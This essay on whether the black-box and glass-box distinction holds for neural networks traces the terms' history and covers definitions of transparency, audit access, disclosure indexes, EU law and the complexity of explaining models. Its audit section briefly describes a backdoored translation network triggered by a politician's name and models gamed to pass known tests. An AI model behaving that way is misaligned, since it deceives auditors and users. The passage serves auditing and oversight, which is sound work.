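# Transparency of AI models: does the distinction between black boxes and glass boxes hold for modern neural networks?

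## What do "black box" and "glass box" mean?

A black box is a system that people know only by its inputs and outputs. A glass box, which engineers more often call a white box, is a system whose inner workings people can also see. Both terms are older than machine learning, the branch of computing in which programs learn from data, but researchers in the field now use them to classify models. A model is a mathematical function that turns an input into an output. For example, it might turn a loan applicant's records into a risk score, or a German sentence into an English one. Large neural networks, the models behind chatbots and translation services, usually count as black boxes, while linear regressions and decision trees usually count as glass boxes.

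A model can be a black box for two different reasons. Someone may have restricted access to its internals, or the internals may be accessible but nobody can understand them.

### Sealed boxes

The historian of science Peter Galison, in an interview with the magazine *Cabinet* (2003), traced "black box" to radar work in the Second World War. Engineers could use the circuit inside a box if they knew what it did, without knowing how it was laid out. The word-history entry *black box* quotes a 1949 article from the *Bell System Technical Journal* that applied the same idea to the transistor, then a new device. According to the article, a circuit designer could conveniently ignore the transistor's physics, because any black box with the same electrical behaviour at its terminals would act in the same way.

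In the 1950s and 1960s the term passed to cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. *Building the Black Box* (Petrick, 2020) recounts how cyberneticians extended the engineers' concept to many sciences and eventually even to the human brain. The fullest early treatment is a chapter in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) by the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby. He imagines an engineer who must deduce what is inside a sealed box by applying any voltage or shock to its input terminals and watching its output terminals. The problem was sometimes literal, as when a secret, sealed bomb-sight went wrong and somebody had to decide, without opening it, whether to send it for repair or scrap it. A child learning to work a door handle is in the same position, since the latch is out of sight.

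Ashby called the running record of a box's inputs and outputs the protocol. For a box that had fallen from a flying saucer, the protocol might begin with the experimenter doing nothing while the box hums at 240 cycles per second; a minute later the experimenter pushes a switch and the note rises to 480. Everything anyone can learn about the box comes from rearranging this record, but different mechanisms can produce the same record. "The behaviour does not specify the connexions uniquely," Ashby wrote, and he described two machines to show it. In one, an axle turns a heavy wheel through a spring, and the wheel drags in a trough of liquid. The other is an electrical circuit with an inductance, a resistance and a capacitance. When their values are matched, the same inputs produce the same readings on both output dials, however long the experiment runs, so an experimenter who sees only the dials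 cannot tell which machine is which. Similarly, a model could arrive at good answers in many ways, and the answers alone do not show which one it uses.

The matching term, "white box", came from Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics. In the preface to the 1961 edition of his *Cybernetics* (1948), a black box is an apparatus that performs a definite operation by a structure we need not know. A white box is one whose builders set the relation between input and output according to a definite plan. Wiener noted that the usage of both terms was not well settled. He used them to describe a way of imitating a black box with a bank of white boxes. Both receive the same random noise, and their outputs are multiplied together and averaged over time. The averages show how much of each white box to mix in so that the mixture behaves like the black box "even though its internal structure may be vastly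 different". An imitation made entirely of known parts can therefore match a system's behaviour and still misrepresent its workings. In 1963 the philosopher Mario Bunge developed a general mathematical theory of black boxes, which he called deliberately superficial because it ignored the structure of the box.

### From circuits to learned models

Complaints about opaque computer programs go back at least to 1974, when the AI pioneer John McCarthy called opacity the field's "disease", as Longo and Kudina (2026) report in *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations*. By the 1990s, "black box" was a common criticism of neural networks. Baron (1994), in *Knowledge Extraction From Neural Networks*, wrote that they appear as black boxes because nobody can explain their decisions. Benítez, Castro and Requena (1997), in *Are artificial neural networks black boxes?*, listed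 the label among the major criticisms of networks and offered an interpretation meant to make it no longer apply. The term's meaning had changed since Ashby, whose engineer could not open the case. Researchers who train a network can see every number in it, but they lack an explanation of what the numbers do.

Other fields use the terms differently. In *Statistical Modeling*, the statistician Leo Breiman (2001) described nature as a black box that takes in variables and produces responses. He also graded the interpretability of the models people use to represent nature, giving a single decision tree an A+ and a forest of a hundred trees voting together an F. In control engineering, the colour describes how a model was built. Ljung (2007), in *Some Aspects on Nonlinear System Identification*, defines a black-box model as one that engineers estimate from data without any specific insight into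 the process that produced the data. This definition covers neural networks, but it also covers a form of linear regression, which machine learning now classes as a glass box.

### Glass boxes

"Glass box" and "white box" took their present sense largely from software testing. In a review of *The Art of Software Testing*, Faught (2002) credits Glenford Myers's 1979 book with setting out both black-box and white-box test design. A black-box tester works from the requirements alone, while a white-box tester reads the program and chooses inputs that exercise particular parts of it. *White Box Testing*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, lists "clear box", "glass box" and "transparent box" as other names for the white-box method. IEEE's *Glass box*, a reference page from the engineers' professional association, states that the distinction concerns "access and visibility".

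Software testers recognized early that being able to read a program's code doesn't make it feasible to test every path through it. In the 2012 edition of *The Art of Software Testing*, Myers gives the flow chart of a small, fully readable program and counts about 100 trillion different paths. At one test every five minutes, trying them all would take roughly a billion years.

Teachers of programming drew the distinction more sharply. In *The black box inside the glass box*, du Boulay, O'Shea and Monk (1981) asked how to present a computer to beginners, who start with almost no idea of the machine their instructions control. They wanted the idealised machine that a programming language presents to be both simple and visible, and a machine can be one without the other. A simple machine has few parts, which interact in ways a beginner can easily grasp. A visible machine lets the beginner watch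 selected parts at work, for instance through a commentary in words or pictures on the screen.

When machine learning researchers adopted the vocabulary, they mostly treated the two as the same. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, a software package from Microsoft, use "glassbox" for models designed to be intelligible, such as linear models and short lists of rules. *Proposed Guidelines for the Responsible Use of Explainable Machine Learning* (2019) uses "white-box" for much the same group, including decision trees, and *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) still puts regression and decision trees at the glass end of the scale. A linear regression multiplies each input by a fixed number and adds up the results. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the data to reach an answer. A person can understand either one by reading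 it, at least when it is small. But "glass" now implies that a reader will understand the model, which is much more than Myers's white-box tester could count on.

### Closed, or open and unreadable

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin is one of the few writers to give both meanings of "black box". *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) defines it as either a function too complicated for any human to comprehend or a function that is proprietary. Her main example of secrecy is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. By her account, COMPAS ignores how serious the current offence is, and many judges may not know this. Publishing the model would let any judge see the omission at once. Her example of excessive complexity is deep learning, the use of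 neural networks with many layers. Publishing such a network would not let a judge see at once what it ignores.

Longo and Kudina separate the same two complaints when they say that the metaphor does "double duty", since people use it both to say that they do not know how a system works and to object that the public cannot scrutinise it. They point out that people who receive disclosed code may not be able to understand it. They add that people can gain a kind of understanding without any access. Drivers for ride-hailing firms, for example, develop tactics for gaming surge prices though they have never seen the algorithm that sets them. The drivers have practical knowledge of the algorithm's behaviour, the kind Ashby's protocol can yield, but they do not know its mechanism.

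Many developers now publish the weights of their language models, the numbers that determine what a model computes. Anyone can inspect these weights, so such a model is a glass box if the term refers to access. It may still be a black box, even to the company that trained it, if the term refers to whether people understand how the model works.

### One neuron, worked by hand

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. Most of them are weights, multipliers that set how strongly one quantity affects another. The basic unit is the neuron, named after the brain cell but far simpler. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products along with another parameter called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed curve. The result is the neuron's activation.

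Suppose a neuron has the inputs 2 and 3, the weights 0.5 and −0.4, and a bias of 0.7. The sum is

(0.5 × 2) + (−0.4 × 3) + 0.7 = 1.0 − 1.2 + 0.7 = 0.5

The curve in this example is the sigmoid, which Ljung gives as the usual choice in simple networks: σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). It squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. For a sum of 0.5, e^(−0.5) is about 0.607, so the activation is 1 / 1.607, or about 0.62. If the second input falls from 3 to 1, the sum rises to 1.3 because that input has a negative weight, and the activation rises to about 0.79, all of which anyone can check with a pocket calculator.

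A network's neurons are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. Today's language models use other activation functions and some additional kinds of layers, but they still compute using multiplications, additions and a few fixed functions.

The weights start out more or less random, and a training program, not a person, adjusts them. The program runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. If the neuron above should have produced something closer to 1, the program might raise its first weight from 0.5 to 0.6, which lifts the activation from 0.62 to 0.67. The program repeats this over an enormous number of examples without recording a reason for any weight's value.

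For a language model, the examples are text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into numbers. The model then does next-token prediction, which means it uses the tokens so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To write a sentence, the software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A neural translation system can work in the same way, with the source sentence as part of its input.

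Each step is easy, but there are many of them. A model with a billion weights, if it uses them all, needs about a billion multiplications for a single token. At one per second, that would take a person more than thirty years. They would then have the right token but no idea why it was right, because the numbers in a large network are hard to interpret. If the first input to the little neuron is the number of payments a borrower has missed, its weight means that each missed payment adds 0.5 to the sum. In the middle of a large network, the inputs are activations of other neurons, which nobody has labelled, so a reader can see that a weight is −0.4 but learn almost nothing from it.

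### What depends on the answer

People need to know different things about how a model works. A translator revising a machine's draft may want to know whether the machine chose a word because of the previous sentence or merely because the word is common. An auditor has to judge whether a credit model treats applicants lawfully, including future applicants, and a sample of past decisions may not settle that. A defendant in court is concerned with one particular score. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, and Rudin calculates that if clerks mistype one entry in a hundred, over half of the forms will contain an error. Such errors have sometimes decided whether a person got bail. Safety researchers face the hardest form of Ashby's problem. A model that behaves well in every test may do so for reasons that also hold outside the tests or for reasons that do not, and its recorded behaviour can look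 the same either way.

All of these people need to know more than whether a model is a black box or a glass box. They need to know whether anyone can inspect its weights and activations, say what its parts do, and give the reasons inside it for a particular output. Reading a short decision tree seems to answer all three questions. With a translation system or a large language model, a person may have every weight and activation and still be unable to answer the other two. Does the division between black and glass boxes still hold for such models?

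## What would make a model transparent?

Researchers and philosophers have proposed several definitions of transparency, and the same network can meet one but not another. A translation system is a good test case. In *Unsupervised Quality Estimation for Neural Machine Translation*, Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues (2020) trained a network to translate Estonian into English and gave it a Wikipedia sentence that means "Nile perch and kapenta are fished from Lake Tanganyika" (kapenta are small freshwater fish). The network wrote "There is a silver thread and candle from Tanzeri."

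The team trained the network on public collections of translated text and published all its weights, so anyone who wonders about the silver thread can download them. Nothing about the system is secret, but making it transparent would take something more.

### Following the steps and naming the parts

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) considers the transparency of the whole model, its parts, and its training procedure.

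A model as a whole is simulatable if a person, given the input and the parameters, can work through every calculation that leads to the output in reasonable time. The Estonian network is a transformer. Suppose it uses 60 million weights for each token, about as many as the first transformers had. At one multiplication a second, a person would need about twenty years to work through the fishing sentence. Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective, but this network would not be simulatable whether the limit were a minute or a month.

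A model is decomposable if every input, parameter and calculation has a meaning someone can put into words. A node in a medical decision tree, for example, might stand for "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". The Estonian network's inputs and outputs have such meanings, since they are pieces of Estonian and English words, but the numbers in between are harder to interpret. In *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, Demichelis (2024) writes that it is impossible to know what the number 0.42 means at neuron 456. He treats this as a matter of principle, but it is an empirical claim that researchers can test by looking for the meaning.

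Lipton's last notion, algorithmic transparency, concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, mathematicians can prove that training will settle on a single best solution, even on data nobody has seen yet. They have no such proof for deep networks. In one experiment, Fomicheva and colleagues trained four copies of a translation network that differed only in their random starting numbers, and averaged their predictions. Averaging makes sense only because the copies end up different. If one copy writes "silver thread" and another does not, there is no way to predict from the training procedure which one will.

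So a completely open network can fail all three tests. Lipton points out that people fail them too, since nobody can observe another person's reasoning step by step. He concludes that anyone who calls a model interpretable should first say which definition they mean.

### The algorithm, the code and the run

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), the philosopher Kathleen Creel instead distinguishes three things scientists might know about software that they depend on but that is too complicated for them to check. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules that turn an input into an output. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened in a particular run, with particular data on a particular machine.

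Code can be readable without being structurally transparent in her sense. Cosmologists had long relied on two software packages, CLASS and CAMB, before a team computed the same function with both and compared the results. The team found coding errors that the field had not known about, even though users could read the code.

Creel thinks the deeper problem with neural networks is functional. She grants that someone with the weights and the input could trace the response of thousands of neurons, layer by layer, and so predict the output. They would then know how the computation runs, at least in a small network, but not why the network succeeded or how much each neuron had contributed, so they would not know the rule it had learned. In the Estonian case, the published code describes how the layers connect and how to multiply the numbers, but contains nothing about fish.

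The same sentence also illustrates run transparency, which is easy to overlook. Fomicheva and colleagues also ran their network with dropout, a technique that switches off a random share of the neurons, here 30 per cent, each time the network runs. On one such run, the network translated the fishing sentence as "The puzzle is being caught in the chicken's gavel and the coffin." The weights and the Estonian sentence were the same as before. Somebody who studied only the weights and the code could not tell which neurons had been off, and so could not explain why the translation mentioned a coffin. Creel's example is a telescope that hangs from a high-altitude balloon, where cosmic rays can flip single bits in the computer's memory, so a scientist who knew the algorithm and the code perfectly could still be misled by the data.

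Creel also finds Lipton's idea of simulation incomplete. Many programs have a few paths that are easy to follow, such as one that leads straight to an error message. If following one path were enough, a very tangled program would count as transparent just because it happened to have an easy one. Creel argues that understanding a single output and understanding the model are both valuable, but neither can replace the other.

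### Structure without reasons, and reasons without structure

Her point helps separate two kinds of knowledge that the word "transparent" often covers. Decomposability and structural transparency concern a model's structure, meaning what its parts are and what each does. Run transparency and tracing single paths concern the decision rationale, meaning the reasons inside the model for a particular output. Functional transparency would help with both, because a person who knew the learned rules could apply them to any sentence.

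A model can have a clear structure and an obscure rationale. Suppose someone had labelled each of the thousands of neurons in the Estonian network, one for fish, another for plural nouns, another for place names. For the fishing sentence, a great many of these neurons might make the word "silver" slightly more or less likely. A full list of these effects would be accurate, but it might be no more useful than the list of weights. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a similar difficulty. A computer that followed every molecule in a glass of water would produce "a mountain of computer tape", and its owner would not know how to find the turbulence or the temperature in it.

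A person can also explain part of a model's output without understanding the network. Suppose a translation company adds a glossary to its system, with an instruction to replace the Estonian name of the Nile perch with the English one, whatever the network proposes. When "Nile perch" then appears in a translation, an employee can give the complete reason for it, though the reason for the next word may be unknown.

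### Transparent to whom?

All these definitions mention or assume a person who does the understanding. Humphreys defined opacity relative to that person. A process is epistemically opaque to someone at a given time if they do not know all of its epistemically relevant elements at that time. It is essentially opaque to them if their nature makes it impossible for them to know all those elements. "Epistemically relevant" means relevant to justifying or explaining the result, and Humphreys allowed that what counts as relevant varies. For example, one mathematician may regard a step in a proof as essential, while another finds it too trivial to write down.

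Whether a translation network is opaque depends on which parts of its computation count as relevant. If every multiplication counts, the Estonian network is essentially opaque to all people, because no one lives long enough to examine the work behind more than a few sentences. If only the Estonian words the network relied on and the meanings it assigned them count, the number of relevant elements might be small, and the network is opaque only until somebody finds them. Humphreys held that computer simulations are so fast and complex that no group of people can in practice reproduce or understand them. Creel disagrees about the speed, since a pocket calculator is also too fast to follow, but its user can check the sum afterwards. The obstacles are the length of the computation and the way its steps interact.

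Jenna Burrell's *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016) identifies three sources of opacity, which Doboszewski and Elder's *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) summarises as secrecy on the part of companies or states, technical illiteracy, and scale and complexity. Rudin's two kinds of black box correspond to secrecy and scale; Burrell adds the observer's lack of skill. All three can affect a single translation. A court interpreter who uses a commercial service cannot see its weights because the company keeps them private. If the company published them, the interpreter would probably still need training to read them. The company's engineers already have both the weights and the training, but no one has explained the millions of numbers, so neither disclosure nor training would remove this third obstacle.

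*On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* criticizes Burrell for never defining opacity itself, and treats her opacity of scale as a variant of what Humphreys described. This seems fair, but it does not make her list less useful. Humphreys defines what it is for a process to be opaque to someone, and Burrell's sources of opacity add to this by suggesting what, if anything, would make the process less opaque.

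### How much can a person get at?

How secret a model is depends on how much access people have to it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) names the main levels of access, using some terms from software testing.

| What a person can get | Term in Casper and colleagues | What they could do about the silver thread |
|---|---|---|
| The translated text | Black-box access | Change words in the Estonian sentence and see whether the thread disappears |
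| Some internal information, such as output probabilities | Grey-box access | See how strongly the network preferred "silver" to other words |
| All weights and activations | White-box access | Trace every number, switch parts off, retrain the network |
| Training data, methods and documentation | Outside-the-box access | Check whether the training text ever mentioned kapenta |

The last row can vary independently of the rows above it. A company might describe its training data in detail but withhold the weights, or release the weights but not describe the data. Sources also differ slightly on what each category includes. Casper and colleagues count source code as outside-the-box information, while *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) includes it, together with the training procedure, in white-box access.

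Machine translation researchers use "glass box" in a sense that requires little understanding of the model. The term appears in quality estimation, the task of predicting how good a machine translation is without a human translation to compare it with. Researchers call a clue a black-box feature if it comes from the source sentence and the translation, and a glass-box feature if it comes from the translation system. The glass-box feature is usually the probability that the system gave to each word it wrote, which researchers can use without understanding how the system arrived at it.

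The simplest glass-box measure in Fomicheva and colleagues' study is the average log-probability of the words in a translation,

TP = (1/T) × Σ log p(yₜ | y₍₁₎ … y₍ₜ₋₁₎, x)

where x is the source sentence, yₜ is the word (strictly, the token) at position t, and T is the number of words. The closer the result is to zero, the more confident the system was. To see whether confidence goes with quality, the researchers had professional translators rate thousands of translations in six language pairs from 0 to 100. They then computed the correlation between the ratings and the measure, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. It came to 0.49 for Estonian to English and 0.65 for Romanian to English, but only 0.21 for English to German, where nearly all the translations were good and there was little variation to predict. Averaging the measure over thirty runs with dropout raised the Estonian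 figure to 0.64, about as good as a rival system that had learned from thousands of human ratings.

That result is useful, but confidence can mislead badly in single cases. The translators gave one English translation from Estonian 62 points and another 1 point. The network's average log-probabilities for the two were −0.50 and −0.48, so it was slightly more confident in the translation that scored 1. In that translation, it had given high probabilities to common short words and low probabilities to the words that carried the meaning, and the average hid the difference.

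The researchers also looked further inside the network, at its attention weights. A transformer has many sets of these numbers, which determine how strongly it draws on each source word as it writes each new one. The researchers measured how widely the attention was spread, on the theory that widely spread attention may indicate uncertainty. In five of the six language pairs, even the best-performing set of weights predicted translation quality less well than the plain probabilities did. The attention measure came from deeper in the network, but nobody knew quite what it meant. The researchers note that spread-out attention need not be a bad sign, since words in different languages do not match one to one.

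A year later, *Beyond Glass-Box Features* (2021) extended the label again to cover how confident one can be about the source text. More recent work gives further reason not to read too much into output probabilities. In *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues*, Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense (2026) used them to look for wrong words in translations from English into five languages by two large language models, Aya23 and Llama3-70B. On a scale where 1 means finding every error with no false alarms, the probabilities scored an average of 0.12 with each model, against 0.04 and 0.06 for random guessing. One reason is that a model may split the probability between two correct synonyms, so that each gets a low value. The models' own statements of confidence did about as well as the probabilities but barely correlated with them.

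### What auditors need

Access to a model may be worth fighting for even if it does not bring understanding. Casper and colleagues make this case on behalf of auditors, the outside experts who examine AI systems for risks. When they wrote, AI companies that invited auditors in usually let them do little more than send inputs and read outputs.

Their first objection is that nobody can try more than a small fraction of the possible inputs, so the auditor has to guess which ones matter. Suppose someone has tampered with a translation network so that it reverses the meaning of any sentence containing a certain politician's name. An auditor who never types that name will not detect the tampering. An auditor with black-box access also cannot examine components separately. A filter may be catching an unsafe network's bad outputs, so that the whole system looks well-behaved from outside. The results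 also depend on who designs the questions, and a developer who knows them in advance can adjust the model's answers on the test without fixing the fault.

White-box access gives auditors better tools. They can use gradients, which measure how the output would shift if the input or the weights changed slightly, to search for damaging inputs instead of guessing at them. They can also retrain the model a little to see whether it has a hidden harmful ability. Neither technique requires knowing what the neurons mean, so access is useful even when no one understands the model's structure. To address the worry about leaks, "Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" proposes de facto white-box access, in which auditors run any test they like through an interface that does not let them copy the weights.

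*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* gives more weight to black-box access, treating it as the minimum for an audit. Such access yields concrete evidence about the actual system, works whatever is inside, and produces results that are faithful to how the system would behave in practice. The two positions are compatible, since one concerns the minimum and the other concerns what is enough for a rigorous audit. But the results are faithful only for the inputs the auditor tried, so they would not reveal how the system responds to the politician's name if the auditor never tried it.

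### What companies disclose

Outside-the-box information depends largely on what companies choose to publish. Since 2023, researchers have used the Foundation Model Transparency Index to score the developers of large general-purpose models on 100 indicators, with one point for each. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports an average score of about 40 across thirteen companies, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history. xAI and the image company Midjourney tied for last place with 14.

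The fall is partly due to changes in measurement. The 2025 edition was the first to revise the original indicators (Stanford University, 2025), and the team made several of them stricter, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The set of companies also changed. But some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed in 2024 how much computing power and energy went into its model, but did not in 2025.

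DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential companies that publish their models' weights, averaged 30. Publishing weights counts towards only one of the hundred indicators. Most of the others cover useful information about the company, such as the sources of its training data, the pay of the people who labelled it, water consumption, terms of use and protection for whistleblowers. None of the indicators measures whether anyone can say what the parts of the model do or why it produced a given output, so a company could get a perfect score even if nobody could explain either. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the standardised data needed to track explainability over time does not exist.

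### What the law asks for

The AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, sets transparency requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. These include credit scoring systems but not ordinary translation services. Article 13 requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 86 entitles people seriously affected by a decision based on such a system to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act as adopted set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for both articles, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 13.

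The EU's Court of Justice had already considered what an explanation must contain under an older law, the General Data Protection Regulation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), which it decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a ten-euro-a-month contract because she failed an automated credit check. The regulation gave her a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and she wanted to know what this entitled her to.

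The court held that the company behind the credit check could not meet its duty by sending her a complex mathematical formula or a detailed description of every step in the calculation, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The company had to explain, in terms she could follow, which of her data it had used and how. The court suggested that the company might do this by telling her how far different data about her would have led to a different result. If the company believed that the material contained trade secrets, it had to show the disputed material to the responsible authority or court, which would decide how much she should see.

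A formula is a form of access, and Lipton's simulatability calls for a list of all the steps. The judges considered both inadequate for this customer and asked for something closer to the decision rationale. The what-if answer they suggested is a limited version of that rationale, because two different scoring systems could give her the same answer, just as Ashby's two machines gave the same readings. She could use it to decide what to change before applying again, but an auditor could not use it to determine whether the system treats other applicants lawfully.

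### Does transparency depend on the question?

The ruling fits an argument made in much of the philosophical literature, that no model is transparent without qualification. A statistician may learn everything from a formula that means nothing to a phone customer. Demichelis makes the same observation about communities, since an explanation that satisfies scientists may be useless to literary scholars. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, notes that writers waver between treating transparency as a property of the system and as the situation of the people who face it. Transparency depends as much on the question as on the person asking it. An engineer can find out from a log file why a translation was slow and still may have no idea where the silver thread came from.

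Defining transparency relative to an audience and a question risks making the word meaningless. If every model is transparent to somebody about something, and opaque to somebody else about something else, then calling a model a glass box conveys nothing, and a company can always find a question on which its product counts as transparent. Lipton complained that authors were already declaring their models interpretable without further argument, and a definition that varies by audience would make this easier.

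But a relative term can still have a definite answer, just as whether a key fits depends on the lock but has a right answer for any given lock. The claim that this network is transparent to its engineers about why it wrote "silver" could be false, and we can test it by asking them to predict what the network will write if the sentence mentions a different fish. Some limits also apply to everyone, since the Estonian network fails the test of simulatability no matter who tries to simulate it. The objection does show that we shouldn't call a model a glass box without saying to whom it is transparent and about what.

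Demichelis is more pessimistic. He argues that complete transparency is impossible because an explanation has to leave things out, just as a map at one-to-one scale would be useless to a traveller. He is right that a complete copy of a model explains nothing, and the Court of Justice told the credit agency roughly the same thing. But a partial account need not be vague or unreliable, since travellers find their way with maps that leave out nearly everything.

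Some questions about a model can be answered without looking inside it. Doboszewski and Elder studied how astronomers turn faint radio signals into pictures of black holes. They argue that scientists can establish that an opaque method is reliable without opening it, provided that other methods give independent checks on its results. Translation often meets this condition, because some people know both languages. Any Estonian who reads English can see that the silver thread is a mistake. But readers can check only the sentences in front of them. Knowing why the network got this one wrong would help them judge whether it will go wrong on sentences nobody has checked.

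## Are linear models and decision trees really transparent?

People often choose linear models and decision trees because they expect to be able to see why the model makes mistakes. They often can when the model is small and its inputs are sensible. For example, a bank that scores applicants with a linear regression can print the weights on one page, and an applicant who objects to a refusal can point to the weight that caused it. But many linear models and trees are very large, and even a small one's decisions can be hard to explain.

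### Large models and tangled weights

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton denies that linear models, rule lists or decision trees are intrinsically interpretable. With enough inputs or enough depth, any of them can be less transparent than a compact neural network. At one multiplication a second, a person would need nearly three hours to work out a single prediction from a linear model with 10,000 inputs. A network with four inputs, three hidden neurons and one output neuron has only 15 weights. A person with a pocket calculator could work through it in a few minutes, so it is more transparent than the linear model if the test is simulatability, meaning whether a person can step through all of a model's calculations in a reasonable time.

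A decision tree can be enormous even when each decision takes few steps. A tree twenty questions deep can have over a million leaves, the end points that hold its answers, but each applicant's decision uses only twenty questions. Lipton therefore suggests that there may be two kinds of simulatability, one based on the size of the model and one on the length of the computation. An applicant can follow her own path through the tree, but an auditor who wants to know how it treats applicants in general has a million paths to read.

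A linear model's inputs can also be hard to interpret. To match the accuracy of a deep network, engineers often have to give the model inputs they have built by hand. A hospital model might use the logarithm of the ratio of a patient's highest pulse in the last six hours to their average pulse the day before. The model has a single clear weight for this quantity, but few doctors could say what the quantity means. Deep networks usually take raw or lightly processed data, so at least their inputs are familiar.

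Even when every input is familiar, its weight can mislead. Suppose a model predicts the price of a flat, in thousands of euros, from its area in square metres and its number of rooms, and every flat in the training data happens to have exactly 25 square metres per room. These three formulas then fit the data equally well:

- price = 4 × area
- price = 100 × rooms
- price = 6 × area − 50 × rooms

For a flat of 75 square metres with three rooms, all three formulas give 300. But their weights on rooms are 0, 100 and −50, and the data give no reason to prefer one formula over another. Their predictions differ only for flats that break the pattern. For a flat of 75 square metres with four rooms, they predict 300, 400 and 250. Each weight correctly describes its own formula, but a buyer cannot use any of them to determine what a room is worth.

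Real inputs are rarely perfectly correlated, but strong correlation has much the same effect. Rudin notes that very different linear models can then perform equally well. Lipton gives the example of a flu risk model, in which the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy and weak immunity. He also describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk. The asthmatic patients in the data had died less often because doctors had treated them more aggressively. Anyone could see that the model lowered the predicted risk for asthma, but it took medical knowledge to see that a hospital should not use the model to decide who needs treatment first.

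### How hard is it to explain one decision?

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, proposed a way to compare kinds of model without relying on anyone's sense of what is readable. They chose questions that a person might ask about a model's decision and worked out how much computation it takes to answer them for each kind of model. They call a kind of model more interpretable if answering the questions takes less computation.

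If a journal let a machine accept or reject papers, a rejected author might ask for the smallest change that would have got the paper accepted. The editor might instead give a sufficient reason, which is a set of facts about the paper that guarantees rejection whatever the rest of it is like, such as being over ten pages long and using a font smaller than 11 points. The editor might also give odds, such as that the journal accepts only one in twenty papers that do not cite it.

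Suppose the journal uses a linear model with four yes-or-no inputs: whether the paper has a new result (a), a clear motivation (b), an acceptable length (c) and a citation of the journal (d). Each counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no, and the model accepts the paper if

4a + 3b + 2c + d ≥ 5

A paper with four yeses scores 10, and the model accepts it. To find the smallest sufficient reason, take the inputs with the largest weights first and assume the worst about the others. The new result alone guarantees only 4 points, which is too few, and no other single input guarantees more. Adding the clear motivation guarantees 7. The smallest sufficient reason therefore has two members. The method works for every linear model, because the inputs that contribute most to a decision guarantee at least as much as any other set of the same size. (For an input whose answer is no, the contribution is the weight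 with its sign reversed.)

However, this answer is not unique. A new result and an acceptable length guarantee 6 points. A new result and a citation guarantee 5, as do a clear motivation and an acceptable length. The editor could truthfully give any of four different two-part reasons for the same acceptance, so the decision has no single reason even though the whole model fits on one line.

The smallest change that would reverse the decision is just as easy to find. Without the new result, the paper would score 6, which is still enough for acceptance, but without the motivation as well it would score 3 and be rejected, so the smallest change is to two inputs. The odds of acceptance are harder to calculate when some inputs are unknown. If the editor knows only that a paper has a new result, there are eight possible combinations of the other three inputs, and seven of them lead to acceptance.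 With forty unknown inputs there would be over a trillion combinations, and considering the largest weights first does not help to count the ones that lead to acceptance.

Barceló and colleagues answered these questions for linear models, multilayer neural networks and free binary decision diagrams. These diagrams are like decision trees except that their branches may rejoin, and every decision tree is also a free binary decision diagram.

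| Question about a decision | Decision diagrams | Linear models | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that reverses it? | Easy | Easy | NP-complete |
| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | NP-complete | Easy | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is a given set of inputs a sufficient reason? | Easy | Easy | coNP-complete |
| How many combinations of the unknown inputs give a yes? | Easy | #P-complete | #P-complete |

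"Easy" means that the number of steps a computer needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case, and most theorists believe none exists. For a coNP-complete problem, a computer can quickly check a counterexample. Theorists think Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are even harder, since just checking a solution can be coNP-complete. #P-complete problems involve counting, and theorists think they are the hardest in the table.

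Neural networks are the hardest to explain on every question, although linear models are equally hard on counting. This supports the usual division between glass and black boxes. But neither linear models nor trees are easier to explain on every question. The smallest sufficient reason is easy to find for a linear model and hard to find for a tree, and the reverse is true for counting.

Anyone can read off the path that led to a decision tree's output, but that path need not be the shortest reason, meaning the smallest set of facts about the case that guarantees the same decision. Suppose a lender's tree first checks whether the applicant has a high income and, if so, whether she has held her job for long. It approves the loan if both are true. In all other cases it checks whether she has a guarantor, and approves if she does. An applicant with all three is approved on her income and job,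 although her guarantor alone would have been enough. In a large tree, a search for the shortest reason may have to consider a vast number of sets of facts. Counting the combinations of answers that lead to approval is easy, because every leaf covers a known share of all combinations (a leaf three yes-or-no questions down covers one eighth), and a computer only has to add up the shares of the leaves that approve.

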